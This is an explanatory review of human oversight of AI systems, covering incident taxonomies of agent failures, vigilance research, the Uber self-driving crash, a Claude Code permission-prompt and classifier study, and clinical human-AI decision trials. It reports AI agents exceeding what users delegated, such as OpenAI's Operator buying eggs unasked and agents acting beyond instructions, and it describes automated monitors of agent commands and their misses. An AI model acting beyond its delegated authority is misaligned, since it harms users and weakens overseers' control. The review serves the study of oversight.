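These links are inferred from the structure of each set-up, and Chiodo and colleagues did not measure them. A bank could test them by planting the same errors in three batches of files, having similar officers handle each batch under a different set-up, and recording which errors got through and why.

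Such a test would have to separate how often a fault arises from how often the person catches it. The same credit model makes the same scoring errors whether the officer can only block its letters or can also rewrite them, so changing the set-up from trivial monitoring to endpoint action changes what the officer can do after an error but need not make errors less frequent. In involved interaction, more exchanges give the officer more chances both to catch errors and to introduce them, and the bank could learn which effect is larger only by measuring them.

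### A taxonomy built from incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied recorded failures. They took 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as of June 2026. To find cases involving AI agents, they searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Their definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants.

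Wang and colleagues had 950 candidates after removing duplicates from their search results. They excluded 135 that did not involve a deployed agent, 52 in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, leaving 695 incidents. To check the search, they screened a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 that qualified. If that rate holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that belonged in the study.

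Two researchers described what had broken down in 200 of the incidents, grouped similar breakdowns, and revised the groups with their team over more than sixteen rounds. They ended up with 12 failure modes in three stages: during the interaction, after something has gone wrong, and over time. They also coded the agent's autonomy in each incident as low if the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and high if the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents and high in 242.

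| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 |
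| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 |

In the largest failure mode, boundary violation, the agent does more than the user thought they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. Unclear provenance means that people cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it. In the third-largest mode, nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people.

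All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy but take different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected failure is usually an error in a document that looks correct. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, delivered a report to the Australian government with invented references, which an outside academic noticed after publication. At high autonomy, the agent builds on its own error or passes it on. A coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the flaw affected more than 170 applications.

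Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it does. Their data support the first claim better than the second, because a failure mode can occur at both levels of autonomy and still be a hundred times rarer at one. They also acknowledge that they derived the failure modes mainly from low-autonomy incidents, which made it less likely that high-autonomy incidents would need their own categories. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so comparing the two levels partly means comparing newer systems with older ones.

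The counts also do not show how common each failure is. Estimating that would require knowing how many times people used agents without trouble, which neither collection records. The collections contain what somebody noticed and published, so they may over-represent severe harm, consumer products and English-language news. A mistake that a bank catches internally rarely appears. Limited visibility has the smallest count, perhaps partly because people seldom report what they could not see. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from differences between the counts.

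### How well the categories work

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) follows a widely used method by Nickerson and colleagues, which requires the categories along each dimension to be mutually exclusive and together cover every case. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) also lists reliability, meaning that different people classify the same thing the same way. For a taxonomy of failures, it is at least as important that different categories point to different remedies.

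Neither taxonomy meets the test of **exclusiveness** when used to label whole incidents. Wang and colleagues allow several modes per incident, and their counts total 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident. Chiodo and colleagues find all five kinds of failure in a single fatal crash of an Uber test car. Their categories overlap less when used to label individual causes, but some causes still fit two categories, as with the tired officer on a double shift.

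*Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) handles overlaps by sorting events into procedural deviations, interface problems and a "coupled" class, in which a poor display triggers or worsens a departure from procedure. A combined class works with two categories, but five categories have 26 possible mixtures, so it is more practical to label each cause separately and record which one led to the next.

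Chiodo and colleagues achieve broad **coverage** partly by ending each list with a catch-all entry such as "other external pressures". Few failures fall outside the lists as a result, but a catch-all entry gives little information about the failures it covers. Wang and colleagues have better evidence of coverage, because all 23 incidents their search had missed fitted an existing mode. However, their scope is narrower, because they exclude failures that occur entirely among agents. They also had no incidents in which agents acted for parties with conflicting interests, the case they consider most likely to require a thirteenth mode.

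For **consistency**, Wang and colleagues had two researchers independently code 139 incidents and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they always agreed. Correcting for chance matters most for rare modes. Limited visibility applies to about 5 percent of incidents, so two people who assigned it at random at that rate would still agree on about 90 percent of them. The kappas for the 12 modes ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role, and the kappa for autonomy was 0.95. Even the lowest is respectable. Drift probably applied to only about 11 of the 139 incidents, in which case about five disagreements would explain its score. But the two coders had written the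 definitions together over more than sixteen rounds, and a newcomer with only the written codebook might agree with them less often.

Chiodo and colleagues report no comparable test, and their categories appear harder to apply consistently. They list poor safety culture among exogenous circumstances, but count a lack of safety culture as a workflow failure when they summarise the Uber crash. Sterz and colleagues instead use three groups (technical design, individual factors and environment). They treat training as an individual factor and time pressure as part of the environment, while Chiodo and colleagues put training under the interface and time pressure under the workflow.

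Incentives are even harder to classify. Gaube and colleagues, who group the factors that enable oversight into human, technical and organisational ones, warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Such a target is plainly organisational in their scheme. In the scheme of Chiodo and colleagues, one analyst might classify it under process, as a conflict of interest, and another under exogenous circumstances, which include "inappropriate workplace requirements".

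The five categories are most useful for choosing remedies, because they tend to identify who has to act. Developers can repair a model, managers can change a quota, designers can rearrange a screen, and legislators can amend a law. Disagreement over how to categorize a failure does little harm if both categories point to the same person. Misclassifying the productivity target is more harmful, because calling it exogenous suggests that the bank cannot change a target it set itself.

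Investigators often need to ask more specific questions within a category. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person can monitor a system successfully only if the relevant information is available, she detects it, and she interprets it correctly. If the officer missed a mistyped age, the bank should find out whether the screen showed the date of birth, whether she noticed it, and whether she realised that it affected the score. Depending on the answer, the bank might add the date of birth to the screen, highlight it, or teach her how the model uses age.

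The modes of Wang and colleagues instead show when a user needed help. They separated "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because the user's options differ. A user who has no time to stop the agent needs a pause before it acts, while one who tries to stop it and fails needs a stop command that works. The modes are less informative about causes. If an error goes undetected because a quota leaves reviewers forty seconds per file, an additional reviewer will miss it too. The bank would have to trace the failure to the quota before choosing an effective remedy.

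## Monitoring: why attention fades when little goes wrong

Even well-rested people miss errors on a quiet shift, for at least four reasons other than fatigue, which is the usual explanation. Suppose the bank moves its loan officer onto the loop, so the machine sends each letter after an hour while she watches the list for anything that looks wrong. She may miss a bad letter because she has been watching for too long, which is the vigilance decrement. She may have stopped looking closely because the machine has such a good record, which researchers call complacency. Bad letters may be so rare that she no longer expects one. And if the program asks her to confirm some letters, she may have clicked "yes" so often that she no longer reads the question, which is habituation and leads to approval fatigue.

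| Mechanism | What makes it worse | How the bank could test for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vigilance decrement | Time on watch | Plant the same error early and late in a shift |
| Complacency | The machine's good record | Give two groups the same errors, but machines with different records |
| Missing what is rare | Few errors among many letters | Plant an error in every 50 letters for one group and in every 1,000 for another |
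| Habituation | Harmless prompts already answered | Plant the same dangerous prompt fifth and fiftieth |

In real workplaces the four tend to occur together, because a machine with a good record also produces few errors, long quiet shifts and many harmless prompts.

### Mackworth's clock

Research on vigilance began with British airborne radar observers who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines in the Second World War. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written for the US National Academies, the observers were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

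Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, and report whenever it skipped a step. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, about once in every hundred movements. People's accuracy in detecting the skips fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Later studies of other tasks found that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

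Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully. Another group was waiting for a telephone call, and their detection rate rose sharply when it came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more skips, but this made no difference. Telling people in advance that a moment matters may therefore help less than interrupting them. However, the call combined an interruption with encouragement, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

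Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, mainly follows the debate through signal detection theory, which needs two numbers. For the loan officer, these are her **catch rate**, the share of the machine's errors that she notices and stops or corrects, and her **false override rate**, the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly rejects or changes. Her ability to tell good letters from bad ones, called sensitivity, is

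d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve.

Suppose she stops 80 percent of the bad letters and 10 percent of the good ones in her first half-hour, for a d′ of 2.1. An hour later, she stops only 60 percent of the bad letters. If she now stops only 3 percent of the good ones, her d′ is still 2.1. She can tell the letters apart as well as before, but she wants stronger evidence before stopping one. If she still stops 10 percent of the good ones, her d′ has dropped to 1.5, which means she has become worse at telling them apart.

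Many experiments seemed to show a drop in sensitivity, but Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that this could be an illusion. In an easy task, people raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further, so a stricter threshold shows up only as missed signals and looks like lower sensitivity. Thomson's team asked people to watch a series of words and respond to names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added names of animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When they compared only responses to these names and to the targets, they found that people's thresholds had become stricter but their sensitivity had not declined.

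*The vigilance decrement* agrees with critics that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older research. A third possibility is that people briefly stop paying attention altogether, by looking away or thinking about something else. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three: lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses. When other researchers applied the same method to a large earlier dataset, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. The distinction matters in practice because a clearer screen may help an officer who can no longer tell the letters apart, but it won't help one who is looking out of the window.

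These results apply better to someone watching a road or a radar display than to someone reading documents. The signals in most vigilance experiments are brief, and people miss brief signals more often than those that stay visible. A loan application stays on the screen until the officer deals with it. Detection does not always decline over time on complex displays either. In experiments by Adams and colleagues with 6 to 36 sources of signals, it hardly declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

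### When errors are rare

*The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When larger disks were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them but also gave fewer false reports, which suggests that they had become more reluctant to report anything.

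Such reluctance can be sensible. Take the officer who stops 80 percent of bad letters and 10 percent of good ones. If one letter in ten is bad, almost half of the letters she stops are bad. If one in a thousand is bad, she stops about 125 good letters for every bad one. Her colleagues will complain, and she will probably start to demand more evidence before she stops a letter. She will then delay fewer good letters but catch fewer bad ones. A better machine makes bad letters rarer, so it can lower the share of them that she catches.

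Part of the vigilance decrement may be this same adjustment. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for the idea that people at first overestimate how often signals will appear, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. On this account, someone who misses more errors in the second hour may have learned what to expect rather than become tired or inattentive.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practise a task with frequent signals later do better than people who first practise with rare ones, whether the later signals are frequent or rare. This is a problem for a bank that trains new officers on live letters from a good model, because the officers will rarely see an error while they learn.

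### Complacency towards a reliable machine

Mackworth's participants had no machine to rely on. People who do have one may monitor it less than they should, typically because it rarely fails. This is called complacency. A complacent officer never opens the payslips, whereas an officer with automation bias sees them but gives them too little weight.

People are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails, and they are more complacent in complex tasks than in simple ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed this research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash involving a self-driving test car. The report cites a 1993 experiment in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found complacency in people monitoring several simulated industrial systems, and later evidence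 from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

Checking a reliable machine less often can be reasonable. The cheese-factory operator who obeyed every alert was following the best policy available. The word "complacency" implies a criticism, and a NASA report that the NTSB quotes defines it as resting on an unjustified assumption that all is well. To show that an operator was complacent, an investigator therefore has to show that the operator checked less often than the machine's record and the consequences of a failure warranted.

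### The Uber crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
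| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle; the car is travelling at 44 mph | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted path is outside the car's | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
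| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible; suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
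| 0.02 | Disengages when she turns the wheel, at 39 mph | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | Already disengaged | Brakes |

Chiodo and colleagues write that the system first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and began evasive action. The NTSB gives a slightly different account, in which the system at that moment had only a plan to steer around an object partly in its lane. It recognised an emergency 0.3 seconds later, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had designed this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

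Chiodo and colleagues also list fatigue among the causes, but the NTSB ruled it out. The operator could have slept for seven hours the night before, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Chiodo and colleagues point to the 19 minutes in which the car drove itself without her having to do anything, but that would be a reason to suspect a vigilance decrement or complacency rather than fatigue.

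The vigilance decrement does not explain her behaviour well, because Mackworth's participants gradually got worse at a task they were trying to do, whereas she was looking elsewhere from early in the drive. She had put her phone in the centre console before setting out, and it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came more than 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

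Complacency is a more plausible explanation. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. However, investigators found no sign that Uber had ever looked at footage of her earlier shifts, so there is no evidence of whether she watched the road more closely when she was new. She might have watched her phone even in an ordinary car.

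The driver could still respond to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. The crash alert came a fifth of a second before impact, after she had already looked up.

The causes fall into all five categories of failure. Among the **machine components**, the self-driving system could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it never detected that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking during self-driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could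 interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The late alert was a failure of **process and workflow**, as was Uber's decision about five months before the crash to cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. That left no second person to watch for problems or remind the operator to pay attention. Managers rarely reviewed the camera footage, although their checks in the year before the crash had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

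The human-machine interface showed the route and the car's movement on a tablet, but did not warn the operator that the system kept reclassifying an object ahead. Chiodo and colleagues instead blame the interface for creating an environment where she could watch a video. That seems closer to a workflow failure, because Uber already had a camera pointed at her and seldom used it. The human failure was that she watched her phone instead of the road.

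**Exogenous circumstances** included Arizona's weak oversight of such tests and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking methamphetamine. Chiodo and colleagues also count the law's failure to hold Uber accountable while criminal and civil liability fell on the operator, but this came after the crash, so it cannot have caused it.

### One dangerous prompt among many harmless ones

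Unlike the Uber operator, a person who gets a permission prompt doesn't have to notice that a decision is due, because the prompt stops the work and shows her the question. But she can still answer without reading it.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported a test of how well people handle such prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

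The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. An automated classifier, which judges each command and blocks those it considers dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Habituation during a session predicts the drop from 17 to 5 percent, but it doesn't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Some may already have had the habit of approving everything, while others may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a practice project. The drop may also be partly due to careful readers working more slowly, so that fewer of them reached their fiftieth prompt.

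The testers would have added little to the classifier, because it also stopped 137 of the 143 commands they caught. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier alone.

The study's limits could bias its results in either direction. People working on their own code have more to lose than the testers and may read more carefully, but they don't have an evaluator watching them. Anthropic published the results to justify making the classifier the default for many of its users. It reports no false override rate for the testers, so we cannot tell whether they failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to refuse.

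In real work, users also have the advantage of knowing what they asked for, which the planted commands took away. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A user who reads the prompt can better judge whether they consented. Both posts still recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

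### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and suggests that many users click by reflex. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

By itself, a 97 percent approval rate says almost nothing about attention. Let p be the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. Then

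approval rate = 1 − [p × c + (1 − p) × f].

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent, which is more than Claude Code's users do. A reviewer who stops every dangerous command and 2.9 percent of the harmless ones approves 97 percent, as does one who stops no dangerous commands and 3 percent of the harmless ones. Telling these two reviewers apart requires planted errors or a record of what later went wrong.

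The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that users of the same product often say no when they have something to judge. But it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. Users have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan may still not be what they wanted. Plans are also easier to understand than commands.

People may approve a harmful command because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes an agent that asks to run an ordinary command to build a program. A malicious component of the program reads the user's private login key during the build. The prompt shows only the build command, so even a careful user would probably approve it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, that user lacks understanding, not self-control.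 Missing information explains the testers' results less well, because Anthropic chose commands whose text was clearly dangerous.

Users' settings are better evidence that prompts wear people down. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. Some of these users may work in a sealed environment where mistakes do little harm, but even they have decided that the prompts are not worth answering.

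### What practitioners say about their approvals

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them, and 20.6 percent approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because the answers were self-reported.

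In the interviews, practitioners described a problem of volume as much as boredom. One said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. One who did read the requests found it exhausting.

In the survey, 76.6 percent of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent at requests they did not expect. This strategy could let a reviewer safely approve most prompts quickly and save her effort for the few that matter, but she would still have to read every prompt closely enough to notice which kind it is. Anthropic's testers did poorly even with a command that should have stood out. They were different people in an artificial setting, so their results don't contradict the survey,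 but they are a reason not to take practitioners' accounts of their own care at face value.

Even if dangerous prompts are rare, an engineer can approve many of them in a year. Suppose she answers 100 prompts a day for 250 days, and assume for illustration that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. She sees 25,000 prompts, of which 25 are dangerous. At the testers' average catch rate of 13.6 percent, she stops three or four and approves about 22. At the 5 percent rate that testers showed after 50 prompts, she approves about 24. Even if she caught 99 percent, she would have a 22 percent chance of approving at least one during the year, assuming her misses are independent.

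Reading every prompt, at 15 seconds each, would also take her 25 minutes a day, or about four hours for every dangerous command she encountered. She would find nothing for most of that time, and she could not tell whether that was because she was careful or because there was nothing to find.

People may also differ widely in ways the average doesn't show. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the same result could come from everyone catching about one in seven dangerous commands or from one person in seven catching them all. In the second case, if a company had seven such engineers and each saw 25 dangerous commands, one engineer would reject all 25 while the other six approved all of theirs.

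## The single final decision: why a last check misses errors and adds new ones

An endpoint action leaves the final decision to a person. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI system's output before it takes effect.

Much depends on this decision because it comes late in the process. As Chiodo and colleagues point out, the person sees only the last step of the machine's work. A loan officer cannot recover what the program left out of the file, and if she misreads the file, no one after her will catch the mistake.

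The person making the final decision may also have to correct an error, not just notice it. Chiodo and colleagues note that common designs require the person to correct the machine's output, which can take as much skill as producing it, whereas recognising an error may take less. When the only options are "approve" and "refuse", rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, but a doctor who doubts one of fifty possible diagnoses still has to find the correct one.

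### When a final check raises accuracy

Suppose there are two possible answers and the machine is right with probability p. The officer has a catch rate c and a false override rate f. Without her, the share of right answers is p. With her, it is

p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × c.

The first term is the right answers she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong answers she corrects. Subtracting p shows that she raises accuracy only if

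(1 − p) × c > p × f.

Suppose the machine is right 95 percent of the time, and the officer catches 30 percent of its errors and wrongly overrides 3 percent of its correct answers. In 1,000 files, the machine makes 50 errors, and she corrects 15 of them. She also wrongly overrides 28 or 29 of its 950 correct answers. Accuracy falls from 95 to 93.65 percent.

Her small false override rate applies to nineteen times as many files as her catch rate, so she would have to catch 57 percent of the errors to avoid lowering accuracy. If the bank bought a model that was right 99 percent of the time, an officer with the same false override rate would lower accuracy even if she caught every error.

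Suppose the officer ignores the recommendation and judges every file herself, and that she is right with probability h whether or not the machine is. Her catch rate is then h and her false override rate is 1 − h, so the condition reduces to h > p, meaning she must be more accurate than the machine. A less accurate officer can improve on the machine only if she can tell which of its answers to distrust.

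Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a more general version of this condition and apply it to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. Two of them, a knee study that used simulated AI advice and a bowel study that used a real tool, show why a high catch rate is not enough. The rates below come from the published counts.

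| | Knee MRI scans | Bowel endoscopy videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine alone | 80% right | 73% right |
| Clinicians alone | 76% right | 77% right |
| Machine's errors that clinicians corrected | 203 of 306 (66%) | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) |
| Machine's right answers that clinicians rejected | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 424 of 7,715 (5%) |
| Final answers | 77% right | 80% right |

The clinicians reading knee scans caught a much larger share of the machine's errors than those watching the bowel videos, but they also rejected a fifth of its right answers, which made its results worse overall. The clinicians watching the bowel videos caught fewer than half of the errors, but still did better than either they or the machine had done alone.

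In three of the seven studies, the clinicians' final answers were more accurate than both their first answers and the machine's. In all three, the clinicians were initially more accurate than the machine, though in one by only about a percentage point. In the other four, the machine was more accurate, and the clinicians' final answers were better than their first ones but worse than the machine's.

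### When a less accurate check is still worth having

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a hospital or bank usually should not. Let L be the cost of an error that gets past the reviewer, and K the cost of a right answer she spoils. Leaving aside the cost of her time, the check is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × c × L > p × f × K.

With the officer's rates from before, this holds whenever L is more than 1.9 times K.

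A doctor might reread only the scans that a machine has called clear. If 50 in every 1,000 of those scans show a tumour, to keep the same numbers, she finds 15 of the tumours and sends 28 or 29 healthy people for a second scan. This lowers accuracy by 1.35 percentage points, but most patients would want her to keep rereading the scans.

The result changes if she can also overrule the machine when it reports a tumour. Some of her false overrides would then send people with cancer home, which is the more harmful mistake. A hospital therefore needs separate catch and false override rates for "clear" and "tumour" results. One overall figure could hide that her check saves lives when the machine reports "clear" but leads to deaths when it reports "tumour".

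### Why people accept wrong answers and reject right ones

A reviewer can give the wrong final answer for several reasons, and they call for different tests.

A person with automation bias accepts the machine's answer despite evidence against it. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study of mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33 and 48 percent of wrong advice. That alone does not establish a bias, since the physicians might have missed some of the same tumours without any advice. A better test compares people's accuracy with and without the machine. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly protect them.

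Selective adherence is the habit of following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found this pattern among 904 people in the Netherlands, and it was as true of advice from a human expert as of advice from an algorithm. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suspect that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made the civil servants more cautious.

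Unwarranted distrust explains more of the knee study's results. Clinicians mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. In 284 cases the clinician's first answer was wrong and the machine's was right, and the clinician switched to the machine's answer in only 46 of them, or 16 percent. In 223 cases the clinician was right and the machine was wrong, and the clinician kept the first answer in 202 of them.

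In each of the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians who kept a wrong first answer outnumbered those who gave up a right one by more than five to one, according to Campagner and colleagues' counts. This fits stubbornness better than the explanation they give, a "dominance trap" in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of fifty physicians in which access to a language model raised scores by only about 2 points, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The gain may have been small because the physicians distrusted the model or because they asked it the wrong questions.

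The clinicians in the knee study committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, so they may have been anchoring, which means staying close to the first answer one has. An officer who reads "refuse" before she opens the payslips could anchor on the machine's answer instead of her own. An experiment can test for this by varying whether people see the machine's answer before or after they form their own.

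### Doctors and a failing heart-sound classifier

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested human oversight of a diagnostic aid that steadily got worse. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system that had been 96 percent accurate in validation.

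The researchers had in fact set the advice by hand. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the advice before they listened. The others judged each recording first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

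Participants' final accuracy averaged 81 percent in the first block, compared with the machine's 90 percent. To score that low, they must have rejected at least 10 percent of the machine's right answers, and about 21 percent if they caught all of its errors. By the last block, in which the machine was always wrong, their accuracy had fallen to 58 percent. This was much better than the zero they would have scored by following the machine, but only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

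In the last block, participants who made their own judgment before seeing the advice scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. With only 24 people in each group, the difference may not hold up in a larger trial, but there is no sign here that judging first helped.

The judge-first group's unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so the recordings had not become harder for them. The machine's advice made their final answers worse than their unaided ones. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, every answer they changed to match it went from right to wrong. Anchoring on the machine's answer cannot explain this, because they gave their own answers before seeing it.

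Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the machine. In the judge-first group, confidence in the unaided answers fell sooner than trust in the machine, even though those answers did not become less accurate. The participants had heard that the system was 96 percent accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as evidence of their own mistake. After the experiment, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, while 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

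The participants could not examine a patient or see other test results, which would have helped them. But a real malfunction would probably be less obvious than a machine that is wrong ten times in a row. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures in the last block may have confused people as well as warned them.

The trial also shows why a hospital has to decide what it wants from a check. It might want doctors and the machine together to outperform the machine alone, or it might only want the machine not to make doctors perform worse than they would unaided. In the first block, the participants did not outperform the machine. In the other three blocks they did, but they performed below their unaided level.

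### Why experience may not help

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians to test whether reviewers improve as they see how their decisions turn out.

Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians could have discovered this from which patients recovered.

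In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, regardless of their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "high" patients and 56 percent of the "low" ones. They then rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, but their average ratings were 70 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

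The physicians' own treatment choices helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65 percent of the "high" patients would recover, compared with 48 percent of the "low" ones, only because more of the "high" patients got the drug. A physician who compared recoveries without considering who had been treated would have thought the labels were correct. The average physician also left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to show how that group fared without the drug.

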